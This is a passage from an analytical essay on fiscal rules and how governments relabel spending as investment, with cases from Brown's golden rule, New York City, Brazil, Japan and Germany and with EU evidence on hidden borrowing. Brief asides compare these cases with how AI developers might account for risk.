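The second dispute was over the dates of the economic cycle, not the definition of investment. On 19 July 2005 the Treasury announced that the current cycle had begun in 1997, not in 1999 as it had previously said. The change added two years of surpluses, worth £12 billion, to the calculation, according to Public Finance's *Anger as Brown redefines economic cycle* (2005).

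The Treasury said it changed the date because the ONS had revised its data on the economy. On the old data, output had been slightly below its sustainable level in spring 1999 and had risen above it that summer, which marked the start of a cycle. On the new data, output hadn't been below that level at all in 1999, so no cycle could have started then. Emmerson thought the new date reasonable, since a small revision can move a turning point by years. Doug Godden of the CBI, a business lobby, thought the revision too small to justify the change and suspected a political motive. He complained that the Treasury was acting as "judge and jury" on its own performance.

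The new date would affect whether Brown met the rule only if the public finances turned out worse than the Treasury expected. The earlier table shows a surplus of 0.4% of national income over the old cycle, based on the Treasury's forecast of a 0.5% deficit in 2005-06. The IFS expected a deficit of 1.1% that year. If the IFS was right, the old cycle would instead show a deficit of 0.2%, and Brown would miss the rule. Adding the 1.0% from the two extra years would give a surplus of 0.8%, and he would meet it.

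Later that year the Treasury also moved the end of the cycle, from 2006 to 2009. Frayne (2005) pointed out in *Meeting the fiscal rules?* that the cycle, which had been seven years long in March, was now twelve. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated that Brown would narrowly miss the rule over the original seven years but meet it over the new period with £16 billion to spare. It called the revisions "fortuitously timed" and wanted an independent body to date the cycle. In 2006 the Treasury Select Committee also found a shortfall on the old dates, of £1.9 billion, according to Professional Adviser's *Brown would have missed golden rule* (2006).

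Both calculations depended on forecasts that proved slightly too pessimistic. By 2009 the Treasury had settled on a cycle from 1997-98 to 2006-07, over which the current surplus averaged 0.14% of national income, or about £2 billion a year. Chote and colleagues found that Brown would also have met the rule over the old period, from 1999-2000 to 2005-06. The redating therefore made no difference to whether he passed, but nobody knew this in 2005, when the change relieved pressure on him to raise taxes or cut spending.

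It also did lasting damage to the rule's reputation. Chote and colleagues listed two further changes that made the rule easier to meet. Brown altered the method for calculating the cumulative surplus in his Budget speeches, and Treasury officials left open the option to stop counting the last year of one cycle as the first year of the next. The IFS researchers thought each change was defensible on its own. Together, the changes undermined the rule because they all helped Brown, and at convenient moments. When the Financial Times surveyed independent economists at the start of 2007, it concluded that "almost none" still used his rules to judge the health of the public finances.

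Chote and colleagues also blamed the Treasury's forecasts, almost all of which had been too optimistic since 2001. In 2002 the Treasury expected a current surplus in every year ahead, but the current budget went into deficit that year and stayed there. Brown put off tax rises and cuts to his spending plans until just after the 2005 election. He could still meet the rule because of the large surpluses from his first term. His successor, Alistair Darling, suspended both rules in November 2008, during the financial crisis. By then the Treasury expected current deficits averaging £37 billion a year over the next cycle, far more than any of the sums in dispute in 2005.

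The ONS decided the road case, and an outside body could follow its reasoning through minutes covering more than two years. In the other dispute, the Treasury itself set the dates of the cycle over which others would judge it, using an output gap that nobody could measure precisely. Even economists who thought the new date reasonable could not know whether the Treasury would have adopted it if it had hurt Brown. An AI developer that chose the period over which to count its own risk would face the same doubt, even if everyone agreed on which deployments reduce risk.

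### Private finance contracts

Brown's critics also objected to the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), which the Treasury had welcomed in its 1998 document as a way to increase efficiency and a new source of finance. Under a PFI contract, a private firm pays for a building such as a hospital, and a public body then pays to use it, often for decades. The payments may also cover services such as cleaning.

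PFI could keep debt out of the public accounts, but it did little to help a government meet the golden rule. Suppose a hospital costs £300 million, lasts 30 years and can be financed at 5% interest. If the government borrows the money itself, the golden rule exempts the construction cost, but £10 million of depreciation and £15 million of interest count as current spending in the first year. If a private firm borrows on the same terms, it needs about £25 million from the government that year to cover the same costs, which also counts as current spending. Current spending is therefore no lower under PFI, and it is higher if the firm pays more interest or wants a profit.

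If the government borrows to build the hospital, net debt rises by £300 million, but under PFI it may not rise at all if the accountants decide that the hospital belongs on the firm's balance sheet. A Chancellor close to the 40% limit therefore had a reason to prefer PFI even where it cost more.

By November 2008 the government had live PFI deals with a capital value of £62.8 billion, of which £38.0 billion was off the public balance sheet, according to Chote and colleagues. Net debt had been £526.8 billion that March, or 36.5% of national income. Adding the £38.0 billion would have raised it to about 39%, just inside the limit. The researchers put all future payments under signed contracts at around £130 billion. Adding those payments would have taken debt to about 45%, but some are for services, which wouldn't normally count as debt.

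It is harder to establish whether ministers used PFI to get round the limit. Chote and colleagues considered it inappropriate to choose a form of finance to keep the headline debt figure low, but PFI could also be good value if a private firm built or ran a hospital more cheaply. The totals don't show which of these reasons decided a given contract. ONS hadn't settled the accounting either, and confirmed in May 2005 that it was looking at whether to include some PFI debts in the public finances.

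Pensions for public employees were a much larger omission. The government counted them as current spending when it paid them, often long after staff had earned them, and left the promised payments out of net debt. By official estimates, these promises were worth £650 billion in March 2006, about 45% of national income and more than all of net debt. That was £120 billion more than a year earlier, and £98 billion of the increase came from a lower discount rate, the interest rate that accountants use to convert future payments into a present value. Including such promises in a debt limit would have made the limit more complete but also more dependent on assumptions.

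### Britain's present rules

Another Labour Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, introduced the present version of the golden rule in October 2024. It tests the current budget in a single future year, so nobody has to date an economic cycle. Critics of Brown had asked for an independent judge, and the OBR now fills that role. The OBR makes its formal assessment only once a year, according to the Institute for Government.

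Another weakness of the new design is that the target year is always the third year of the forecast, so it keeps moving forward and a government can keep promising to tighten its finances later. Ben Zaranko, an IFS economist, raised this problem in evidence to members of the House of Lords, according to Care England's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025). He also thought that the present framework separates current from capital spending more clearly than earlier ones did. His colleague Helen Miller told the same hearing that officials spend too much time trying to game the OBR's assessments of individual policies.

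John Healey, who succeeded Reeves as Chancellor in 2026, passed the test in his first Budget that October. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) shows the £15 billion margin rising to £22 billion a year later, and attributes a fall since the spring to higher interest costs. From 2026-27 the rule also counts a current deficit of up to 0.5% of national income as balance. With national income above £3 trillion, this tolerance is worth more than £15 billion, enough to absorb a correction several times the size of the one for roads.

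Some economists would go further and stop treating the rules as a pass-or-fail test. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *From fiscal rules to fiscal traffic lights* (2026) proposes graded indicators, which the government could first run alongside the existing rules. A Chancellor would then gain less from a revision that happened to turn a small deficit into a surplus. The institute warns against using the change as an excuse to borrow more, and would make it only once the public finances are strong.

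The current argument over classification concerns loans and shares more than roads or wages. Brown's debt limit counted money the government borrowed to lend, because it subtracted only assets that the government could sell quickly. Reeves replaced that measure with one that also subtracts long-term loans and stakes in private companies. If the government borrows £100 million to build a school, the new measure of debt rises by £100 million, but if it lends the money to a battery manufacturer instead, the measure doesn't change, because the loan counts as an asset. If the manufacturer later goes bankrupt and repays only £60 million, the measure rises by £40 million.

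Healey made use of this in October 2026. The day before the Budget, the think tank IPPR expected the government to borrow £20 billion over five years for AI, defence and green energy, and to channel it through two state-backed lenders, the National Wealth Fund and the British Business Bank. IPPR calculated in *Chancellor’s £20bn to invest would cost less than £1 billion in headroom* that interest and running costs would use up less than £1 billion of the government's margin in 2029-30. Norman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that Healey did increase borrowing through state-backed lenders as he sought more money for defence.

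IPPR supports the investment and regards such "creative solutions" as a sign that the fiscal framework is too restrictive. The OBR had warned of the opposite danger when Reeves introduced the new measure. Uhlig's *OBR warns Reeves' debt rule could cause 'worsening fiscal sustainability'* reports the OBR's concern that a Chancellor could "exploit" the "fiscal illusions" the measure creates. If many of the borrowers don't repay, part of the £20 billion will turn out to have been subsidy, and the losses may appear only after the government has passed its test.

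## How have other governments widened what counts as investment?

British statisticians corrected the road figures in 2005 without changing the definition of investment. Other governments have gained more room under their budget rules by widening the definition or starting with a loose one. New York City borrowed to run job-training schemes, Brazil subtracted tax breaks from its surplus target, Japan paid for warships with bonds meant for public works, and Germany treated payments on failed loan guarantees as investment.

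If the rules define investment as construction, an official who records a clerk's wages as a construction cost has mislabelled them. The legislature could instead amend the rules to count clerks' wages as investment, and an official who then recorded them that way would be obeying the law. Either way, the government can borrow more for the same spending. An auditor who compares the accounts with the definition can catch only the mislabelling, so anyone who objects to the wider definition has to take it up with the legislature.

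### New York City's capital budget

New York City's charter required two budgets. The expense budget paid for police, schools, welfare and debt service from taxes and grants. The capital budget paid for streets, bridges, parks and buildings, mostly by selling long-term bonds. This worked as a golden rule as long as running costs stayed in the expense budget.

In *Funding the Capital and Expense Budgets*, Driskell (1977) traces the change to fiscal 1965, when the city put $26 million of job training into the capital budget. The justification was that training creates "human capital" by raising people's earnings for years. That is a serious argument, and it would also justify counting teachers' pay as investment. The next big addition was a retroactive pay rise for city employees, which is much harder to defend as investment because it paid for work they had already done.

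Some wages belong in a capital budget. Driskell counts the pay of people who design or build a school as part of its cost, but not the pay of people who work there once it opens. Pay for planning can therefore count as capital spending or not, depending on whether the planners are working on a particular project.

The figures up to 1975 in the following table show how much the city borrowed through its capital budget each year to pay for operating costs. They come from SEC (1977), an investigation of the city's finances by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator.

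| Fiscal year | Operating costs in the capital budget, $ million |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 26 |
| 1966 | 57 |
| 1967 | 68 |
| 1968 | 68 |
| 1969 | 84 |
| 1970 | 151 |
| 1971 | 195 |
| 1972 | 225 |
| 1973 | 274 |
| 1974 | 564 |
| 1975 | 722 |
| 1976 | 654 |
| 1977 | 615 |
| 1978 | 633 |

The total for the first eleven years is $2.4 billion, and more than half of it falls in 1974 and 1975. The Citizens Budget Commission, a civic group, compiled these figures in November 1974, so the 1975 figure is a budgeted amount. The SEC staff and the state comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, checked the later figures in this series and broadly confirmed them. The figures for 1976 to 1978 are actual transfers, as reported in *New York City's Fiscal Problems* (1979) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. They include some payments between city funds, so they aren't strictly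 comparable with the earlier ones.

The city did this with the state's permission. New York's constitution forbids a local government to borrow for longer than the "period of probable usefulness" of what it is buying. Since 1918, state law has listed eligible items and the period for each, and the constitution's drafters wanted the legislature's decision to be conclusive. According to the SEC, the city in practice put only items with an assigned period into its capital budget. The legislature could therefore make a running cost eligible for borrowing simply by assigning it a period.

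The state comptroller criticised this in May 1974, about a year before the city ran out of lenders. Education, rehabilitation and environmental protection all bring benefits long after the money is spent, so the legislature could extend the idea until local governments were able "to bond virtually all" their spending. The comptroller objected to borrowing repeatedly for recurring costs, but didn't insist that borrowing pay only for physical assets. Some of the new debt was used to pay the service on old debt.

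Driskell attributes the legislature's consent to the politics of state aid. Each year the city would ask for more money, and legislators from the rest of the state, who thought the city extravagant, would refuse. The city then asked to be allowed to raise the money itself, which cost the other legislators nothing. They assumed that any harm would stay within the city, but its crisis made it harder and more expensive for the state to borrow in 1976.

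In at least one related case, state officials understood what they were approving. In 1974 the legislature let the city credit three years of supposedly excess pension-fund earnings to a single year's budget, even though the funds had lost more than that on their shares. In the governor's file on the bill, the SEC found an internal memorandum that called the measure "the purest form of fiscal gimmickry" but recommended raising no objection, partly because the governor had already agreed to it.

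Borrowing for a cost that recurs every year helps only for a while. Suppose a city borrows $100 million a year for wages and repays each loan in ten equal yearly instalments, plus 6% interest. In the second year it pays $16 million on the first loan. By the eleventh year it pays $100 million in principal and $33 million in interest on the previous ten loans. The new loan no longer covers those payments, and the city still has to pay the wages. To keep borrowing more than it pays on old loans, the city must borrow more each year. New York's figures rose in every year but one up to 1975, although Driskell attributes the growth mainly to decisions to spend more.

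In Britain, the separate limit on debt would eventually have stopped a government that kept relabelling spending as investment. But an overall limit does little to contain an exemption if it has exemptions of its own. New York City's debt limits were 10% of the average value of its taxable property plus a smaller allowance for housing, but the state left some borrowing outside them, including debt for projects that were supposed to pay for themselves. By Driskell's figures, the city owed $12.3 billion in 1975, including short-term notes, against limits of $8.2 billion. Officially, it still had $256 million of unused borrowing capacity.

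Early in 1975 investors stopped buying New York City's debt, partly because the city had been putting operating costs in its capital budget. The city also had $4.5 billion of short-term notes outstanding that year, almost twice what it had borrowed for operating costs through the capital budget since 1965, and it had been repaying old notes by selling new ones. Putting operating costs in the capital budget made the city's deficit look smaller than it was. According to GAO's *Assessment Of New York City's Performance And Prospects Under Its 3-Year Emergency*, the city's recovery plan projected a deficit of about $1 billion for fiscal 1976, but including those costs raised it to about $1.7 billion. For 1978 the same adjustment turned a planned surplus of $31 million into a deficit of $566 million.

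The exemption also failed to protect investment. By 1975, about half of the capital budget was going to operating costs, which left less for bridges and roads. Driskell gives the decayed West Side Highway as the best example of this neglect. The balance became worse under the recovery plan. The table below shows projections from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (1975).

| Capital budget, $ million | Fiscal 1977 | Fiscal 1978 |
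|---|---|---|
| Operating items | 647 | 596 |
| Real capital items | 453 | 333 |
| Share spent on operating items | 59% | 64% |

Between the two years, the city planned to cut real capital spending by about a quarter but the operating items by only 8%. The bias against investment that golden rules are supposed to correct had reappeared within the exempt spending.

### The clean-up and the federal audit

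A state law of 1975 gave the city ten years to move its operating costs back into the expense budget. Moving them immediately would have required another $700 million a year in the middle of the crisis. In February 1976 the state comptroller also issued a much narrower definition of capital spending, which covered only the building or purchase of "major permanent facilities or additions having a relatively long life".

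*New York City's Financial Situation* (Staats, 1977), a response by the head of the GAO to a congressman's questions, compared the city's proposed budget for fiscal 1978 with its latest financial plan. Operating costs paid for by capital borrowing rose from $515 million in the plan to $713 million in the budget. City officials attributed the $198 million increase to the comptroller's stricter definition. If they were right, the city had been counting as investment almost $200 million of spending that the new definition classed as operating costs.

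Staats promised a closer look at these costs, and the audit followed in November. GAO's *Analysis of Operating Expenses in New York City's Fiscal Year 1978 Capital* (1977) found that the city had understated the operating costs in its capital budget by a relatively small amount. The auditors applied the criteria more strictly than many other cities might have, which they thought was in the city's own interest because it needed to win back investors.

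The small understatement the auditors found covers only the operating costs that the city failed to declare. The capital budget also contained hundreds of millions of dollars of operating costs that the city did declare. The audit covers a single year, when the city already had a strict definition to follow and several outside bodies were watching it, so it doesn't show how much the city mislabelled before 1975.

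Nearly everything documented about the earlier period suggests that the legislature enlarged the class of spending that counted as investment. It decided which expenses could be treated as having a useful life, and the city used that permission. An auditor who checked the capital budget against state law in 1974 might have found little wrong. But the city made the practice hard to notice. According to Driskell, its annual debt report listed these items as borrowing for "various municipal purposes", which gave investors no idea that they were paying for job training.

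The borrowing continued after the costs were declared. For fiscal 1978 the city reported a surplus of $32 million under state accounting law, which still let it count $633 million from the capital budget as revenue. GAO put the real operating deficit at about $700 million. The state's permission for the city to depart from standard accounting was due to expire in 1982.

### Brazil's deductions from its surplus target

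Brazil has a golden rule in its constitution, but in the 2000s its governments worried more about the target Congress set each year for the primary surplus, which is revenue minus all spending except interest. Investment counted against the target like other spending, so a government short of money had a reason to postpone roads and ports.

In 2005 Brazil started a pilot programme for public investment after discussing it with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. According to an IMF statement, the programme was worth about $1 billion a year for three years and covered projects likely to benefit the economy and the public finances. The government had selected the projects more strictly, would monitor them more closely, and made full funding depend on following the new procedures. It planned to evaluate the pilot at the end of 2005 and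 gradually extend those procedures to other public investment.

The IMF also said that the pilot did not change how Brazil calculated its fiscal results or exclude any spending from the primary balance. The later budget laws were consistent with this, because they adjusted the target rather than the balance. Suppose the target is a surplus of 100, and the government spends 4 on pilot projects and ends up with a surplus of 96. If it can exclude the projects from the balance, it reports 100 and meets the target. If it can lower the target by 4, it reports 96 against a target of 96 and also meets it. Lowering the target is more honest, since the accounts still show the true surplus, but it lets the government spend the same extra amount.

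A clause in Brazil's yearly budget-guidelines laws allowed the government to lower the target by the amount it spent on the pilot. In 2009 Congress replaced the pilot in that clause with the whole of the Growth Acceleration Programme (PAC), a much larger infrastructure programme that President Lula had launched in 2007. In 2013 Congress added tax breaks and set a combined limit of R$65 billion for that year. The same clause therefore covered the pilot and the later deductions, but the IMF's approval of a small set of vetted projects doesn't extend to PAC or the tax breaks.

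Congresso Nacional's *Projeto de Lei de Diretrizes Orçamentárias para 2014* (2013), the final text of the 2014 budget guidelines bill, set a surplus target of R$116.1 billion for Brazil's central government. It let the government reduce this target by up to R$67 billion for PAC spending and tax breaks, so a surplus of R$49.1 billion, 58% less than the headline figure, would have been enough. The deduction could also cover bills left over from earlier years. A separate clause excluded the large state-controlled companies Petrobras and Eletrobras from the target for state enterprises.

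The bill gave each spending item several codes. One recorded what the money bought, such as staff, investment or other current spending. Another recorded how the item affected the primary result, with a separate number for PAC items. The deduction depended on that number. Neither the article that created the deduction nor the one that set out the codes required PAC items to be coded as investment as well. Ministers decided which projects belonged to PAC, and the programme came to include large housing subsidies for poorer families. Anyone could check the deduction by adding up the PAC items, but the PAC number showed only that an item belonged to the programme. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it exempted everything a developer ran under the label "defence programme".

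Once the deduction included tax breaks, it was no longer limited to investment. A government that cuts payroll taxes may create jobs, but it doesn't acquire or improve an asset. The deduction also became harder to verify. Spending can be checked against payment records, but the cost of a tax break has to be estimated from what people would have paid without it. A claimed reduction in catastrophic risk is hard to verify for the same reason, since it also depends on a comparison with events that didn't happen.

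The R$67 billion limit still restricted how much the government could deduct. By late 2014 it could not reach even the reduced target, and it asked Congress to change the law. In December, Congress removed the limit and allowed the government to deduct all PAC spending and all tax breaks. Together these already exceeded the R$116.1 billion target, so the government could run a deficit and still comply with a law that nominally required a large surplus. The central government ended the year with a primary deficit of about R$17 billion.

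Brazil's Congress widened the class of deductions lawfully and in public, by recorded votes, without anyone having to mislabel a payment. It extended the class from vetted projects to a whole programme, then to tax breaks, and finally removed the ceiling. The government of the time did conceal other costs, by delaying repayments to state banks for benefits they had paid on its behalf, which kept those costs out of the fiscal results. Those delays, unlike the deductions, were a matter for auditors, and the dispute over them contributed to President Dilma Rousseff's impeachment in 2016.

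A ceiling on an exemption is still useful. This one forced the government to go back to Congress and defend its request in public. But the majority that had set the ceiling could also lift it, and did so just when it would have limited the exemption.

### Japan's bonds for warships

Japan's Public Finance Act of 1947 requires the government to pay for its spending without borrowing, except for public works, capital contributions and lending. The bonds that fund these exceptions are called construction bonds. The Diet, Japan's parliament, must approve the scope of public works every year. The government needs a special law to borrow for anything else.

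For decades the government excluded defence from the exception. The Act dates from just after a war that Japan had financed largely with bonds, and in 1966 the finance minister, Takeo Fukuda, told the Diet that military spending was by nature consumption and so unsuitable for construction bonds. The budget for fiscal 2023, which began in April 2023, ended this exclusion by assigning about ¥434 billion of construction bonds to military facilities and ships, around 6% of that year's defence budget.

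The finance minister, Shunichi Suzuki, defended the 2023 decision by pointing to the coast guard. Construction bonds were already paying for its ships and buildings, and he saw no reason to treat similar military assets differently. The argument is reasonable, since a destroyer lasts as long as a coast guard cutter and international standards for national accounts have counted weapons systems as investment since 2008. But the decision covered only facilities and ships, and a minister could use the same argument to add fighter aircraft, which also last for decades.

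Japan therefore openly widened what counts as investment. The government announced a new reading of "public works", the Diet approved it with the budget, and the accounts labelled the ships accurately. The change was easier than in Brazil, where Congress had to rewrite the clause, because Japan didn't need to amend the Act. Japan planned to raise about ¥1.6 trillion for military assets through construction bonds over the five years to fiscal 2027. The annual amount rose to about ¥512 billion in fiscal 2024, and the bonds continued to pay for military assets in fiscal 2025.

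The change had little effect on how much Japan could borrow in total. In the 2023 budget the government planned to sell about ¥6.6 trillion of construction bonds and about ¥29 trillion of ordinary deficit bonds, which special laws have authorised almost every year since 1975. If the ships had stayed outside the exempt class, the government could have paid for them with deficit bonds, but it would have had to admit that it was taking on deficit debt for a military build-up while asking voters to accept higher taxes for defence. A government may want the exempt label because it sounds more responsible, even where the limit hardly restrains borrowing.

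### Germany's rule before 2009

Germany had a golden rule in its constitution from 1969. Article 115 limited federal borrowing to the amount of investment spending in the budget, except to avert a disturbance of the economy as a whole. The constitution didn't define investment, and the finance ministry used a broad definition.

Germany's Constitutional Court considered what counts as investment in a 1989 case about the 1981 budget. It accepted the existing practice but ruled that the government could not broaden the term any further, and it told parliament to define it in law. Parliament did so in 1990, largely keeping the ministry's version. Investment included buildings, equipment, land, shares in companies, loans, payments on guarantees, and grants to others for any of these purposes. It excluded military buildings and equipment, so the barracks and warships that Japan accepted as investment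 in 2023 could not have qualified in Germany.

Many of these items could add to federal borrowing without adding to federal assets. If the government guaranteed a company's bank loan of €50 million and the company went bankrupt, the government had to pay the bank. That payment counted as investment, although the government received only a claim on a bankrupt company.

Article 115 also didn't subtract asset sales from investment. Suppose the government sold an office building for €100 million and bought another for the same price. It would own no more than before, but it could borrow €100 million because the purchase counted as investment, and then spend the proceeds of the sale on wages. The rule didn't subtract depreciation either, so it exempted gross investment, and the government didn't have to repay the debt as the assets wore out.

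The escape clause was at least as important as the definition. In 2004 the federal government borrowed almost €40 billion, far more than it invested, and justified this by the state of the economy. Opposition members of parliament challenged the budget in court. In 2007 the Constitutional Court upheld it because the constitution gave the government wide discretion to judge whether the economy was disturbed, but the court also said the rule plainly needed reform. Governments could borrow more in bad years and had no duty to pay the money back in good ones. The limit also applied only to the planned budget, so a government could plan to stay within it and then exceed it during the year.

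Germany's public debt had risen from under 20% of national income in 1970 to more than 60% by the mid-2000s. The high cost of reunification explains part of the increase, but the golden rule had clearly not kept debt down. In 2007, Germany's council of economic advisers proposed keeping a golden rule but limiting it to net investment. Parliament instead adopted a "debt brake" in 2009, which allowed the federal government a deficit of 0.35% of national income, adjusted for the economic cycle, and made no distinction between investment and other spending.

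Germany's class of spending that counted as investment was too generous from the start. Mislabelling contributed very little to this, since the finance ministry mostly followed the definition, first its own and then the statutory one. The class also didn't grow much over the years, because the court had ruled out any wider reading and parliament had fixed the list in law. Fixing the definition stopped it from getting looser, but also gave legal force to the payments on guarantees and the replacement of old assets that had made it loose.

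Germany's 2025 fund brought back an exemption for investment, and this time the constitution requires the investment to be additional. Under the test Parliament set, investment counts as additional if the core budget devotes at least 10% of its spending to investment. A government that had been investing more than 10% could still move projects into the fund, as long as the core budget met that minimum.

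## How much relabelling do fiscal rules cause?

New York City and Brazil are well known because their governments stretched a category a long way. Governments that left their definitions alone attract less attention, so these two cases can't show how common relabelling is. Economists have tried to measure it across many countries, mostly by studying the EU's limit on budget deficits. Their estimates suggest accounting manoeuvres worth roughly 1% of national income a year in the countries with the least transparent budgets, and little elsewhere. There is almost no statistical evidence on relabelling under exemptions for investment.

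### The choice a government faces

Suppose a government wants to borrow 6% of national income, but a rule limits its deficit to 3%. It can cut spending or raise taxes, exceed the limit openly, or disguise some of the borrowing. *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2000) models this choice with a limit on the measured deficit, which can differ from the true one. In the model, the chance that someone detects the difference depends on its size and on how transparent the budget is.

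A simplified version of the model appears in a study of EU governments by von Hagen and Wolff (2006), *What do deficits tell us about debt?* Let Δ be the rise in debt that the government wants, L the limit, D the deficit it reports and S the borrowing it hides. Leaving out fixed costs, the government chooses D and S to minimise

α(Δ − D − S)² + β(D − L)² + γS²

Here α measures how much it hurts the government to borrow less than it wants, β the penalty for exceeding the limit, and γ the expected cost of hiding, which depends on the chance of exposure and the damage to the government's reputation. At the cheapest mix,

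α(Δ − D − S) = β(D − L) = γS

At that point, a little more real adjustment, open excess or hidden borrowing would be equally costly. The government therefore divides the excess Δ − L among the three in inverse proportion to their costs. The table shows this division for the government that wants 6 and is allowed 3.

| | Real adjustment | Open excess | Hidden borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally costly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
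| Hiding four times as costly | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Open excess four times as costly | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Real adjustment four times as costly | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Harsher penalties for exceeding the limit produce more real adjustment, but also more hiding. Milesi-Ferretti's main result is that better detection reduces hiding and increases real adjustment. The last row resembles a recession, when cutting spending is especially painful. But according to von Hagen and Wolff, Milesi-Ferretti also found that once a budget is transparent, further transparency can stop a government from running the larger deficits that would soften a recession.

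An AI developer that wants to impose more risk than its budget allows could similarly cancel a deployment, exceed the budget openly, or describe a deployment as risk-reducing. If outsiders have little chance of disproving the description, γ is low and the model predicts more relabelling.

### Comparing debt with deficits

A government that hides a deficit usually still has to borrow to cover it. If debt rises by €10 billion in a year with a reported deficit of €7 billion, something outside the reported deficit added the other €3 billion. Statisticians call this gap the stock-flow adjustment, and researchers use it to look for hidden borrowing.

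*It Isn't Just about Greece* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2014) describes how Portugal recorded about €7.4 billion in subsidies to seven public enterprises, including the Lisbon metro, as purchases of shares. Buying shares doesn't count towards the deficit, because the government exchanges money for an asset. But regular payments to cover a company's losses are subsidies and should count. Eurostat challenged the Portuguese government over the payments in 2002, an election year.

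The next table compares that manoeuvre with the relabelling that a golden rule encourages. In each row, the government borrows and spends €100 million.

| What the government pays for, and how it records the payment | Current deficit | Overall deficit | Rise in debt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's losses, as a subsidy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Railway's losses, as a share purchase | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
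| Wages, as wages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wages, as investment | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gap reveals spending disguised as a share purchase but not spending disguised as investment, because investment counts towards the overall deficit like any other spending. A government could relabel its entire wage bill as investment without creating a gap. The method that produced most of the evidence on accounting manoeuvres therefore can't detect this kind of relabelling, which matters most for a golden rule.

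A gap can also have innocent causes. If a government sells a bond for €90 and must repay €110, its debt rises by €20 more than its deficit in the first year, and the difference reverses as interest accrues. Exchange rates change the value of foreign debt, and statisticians may record a tax before the cash arrives. These effects tend to cancel out over time, but a government that borrows to build up a pension reserve can have a positive gap for decades. A large one-off gap may also result from greater honesty. In 1995, Germany officially took over the debts of the agency that had managed East German state firms, adding more than 6% of national income to its own debt.

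### Estimates from the European Union

Von Hagen and Wolff compared debts with deficits in the 15 countries in the EU before 2004, using data from 1980 to 2003. The average gap was 1.56% of national income a year. By 2003, Finland's debt was 64 percentage points of national income higher than its past deficits implied, the largest gap of any country. Greece was second with 43 points, and Britain had only 1. But Finland had run budget surpluses and bought assets with them instead of repaying debt, so the size of the gap alone would make it look more suspicious than Greece.

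They therefore tested whether the gap grew when reported deficits shrank, as it should if governments were moving borrowing out of the deficit. Until 1997 the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. From 1998, when the EU's Stability and Growth Pact put more weight on the 3% deficit limit, the correlation was −0.53. In a model that allowed for differences between countries and for the persistence of debt growth, each extra percentage point in the gap after 1997 went with a reported deficit about 0.25 points lower.

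The link was stronger where the limit was likely to bind. Among governments that ran deficits and expected their debt to grow by more than 3% of national income, the corresponding figure was 0.62 points. The standard error was 0.29, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to more than one point. The link was especially strong for the part of the deficit that rises and falls with the economy, which fits the model's prediction about recessions.

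The estimate of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the gap was deception. Innocent causes may account for most of the gap. But governments may also have used hidden borrowing mainly to spend more, in which case the reported deficit would fall by much less than the amount they hid. This happened in the worked example, where the government relabelled school repairs, used the room this created to spend more on wages, and reported an unchanged surplus.

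Alt and colleagues tested the model's prediction that transparency changes the result. They studied 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007 and scored each country's transparency on criteria such as whether it published medium-term estimates and independently audited accounts. The pact raised the gap by about 4% of national income at Greece's level of transparency, the lowest in the sample, but had no significant effect in more transparent countries. Leaving Greece out gave a similar estimate for a country as opaque as Greece, but this required extrapolating beyond the remaining data.

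Elections affected the gap in more countries. For each year closer to an election, the gap grew by about 1% of national income at Greece's level of transparency and 0.5% at Italy's and Portugal's. The most transparent countries showed no such pattern. In the six countries where the gap could be broken down into components, supposed share purchases accounted for most of the election effect, and unrecorded bills for some of the rest. At Portugal's level of transparency, the two together came to 0.6% of national income, a fifth of the permitted deficit.

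These results support the model, but each country had a single transparency score for the whole period. Countries with opaque budgets may also have had weaker auditors or less trusted governments, and the study can't fully separate those influences from the effect of transparency. In other research, Anke Weber, an IMF economist, studied 122 countries and found smaller unexplained gaps where budgets were more transparent, but Mike Seiferling, who used fuller government balance sheets, found no relationship.

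National fiscal rules, like the EU's pact, may encourage manoeuvres. *Fiscal Rules and Creative Accounting in the EU*, which covers 27 countries from 1991 to 2012, found that gaps were related to the strength of countries' own fiscal rules as well as to membership of the euro. The results give little support to the idea that governments respect rules they chose themselves more than rules agreed with other countries.

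### Disputes over the estimates

Another way to measure manoeuvres is to list them. Two OECD economists, Vincent Koen and Paul van den Noord, found 206 one-off measures, accounting manoeuvres and classification errors in 15 EU countries between 1993 and 2003. About a quarter were Greek. The average effect on the deficit was about 2% of national income a year in Greece and two thirds of a percent in Italy and Portugal. Such a list omits undetected manoeuvres but includes legitimate measures such as tax amnesties.

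The two methods give different results on timing. *Moral Hazard in an Economic Union* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2012) reports that Koen and van den Noord found more manoeuvres before the euro began, when countries were trying to qualify for it, while studies of the gap found more afterwards. Both findings could be right, because governments sold assets before the euro to reduce their debts, which makes the gap smaller and could offset hidden deficits. The years before 1998 are therefore a poor example of how governments behave without rules.

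Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, where they argue that researchers often calculate the gap incorrectly. Official data may record a deficit of 5 as a balance of −5, and a researcher who subtracts this from a rise in debt of 5 gets a gap of 10 instead of 0. In data for 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2024, the correlation between the gap and the primary balance was −0.77 with the wrong calculation and −0.13 with the corrected one. The correction also removed an apparent surge in hidden debt in southern Europe and Ireland after 2008.

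This mistake can't explain the results of von Hagen and Wolff. They subtracted the deficit correctly, and the mistake would make the gap rise with the deficit, whereas they found that it fell. The corrected figures are also flawed, because Alves and colleagues start from the change in debt as a share of national income. If a country's debt is 60% of its income and its income grows by 5%, that share falls by almost 3 points even if the government neither borrows nor repays. Their calculation counts this fall as a negative gap. Their paper is a good reason to distrust claims that large gaps predict future fiscal trouble, but it provides little evidence about whether governments hide current deficits.

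Ordinary recording errors are a better alternative explanation. If a statistician understates a deficit by accident, the gap rises by the same amount, just as it would if the government had hidden that part of the deficit. But such errors should also have occurred before 1998, when deficits and gaps were almost unrelated. They could explain the change only if they became larger or more common just as the pact took effect.

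### Evidence on investment exemptions

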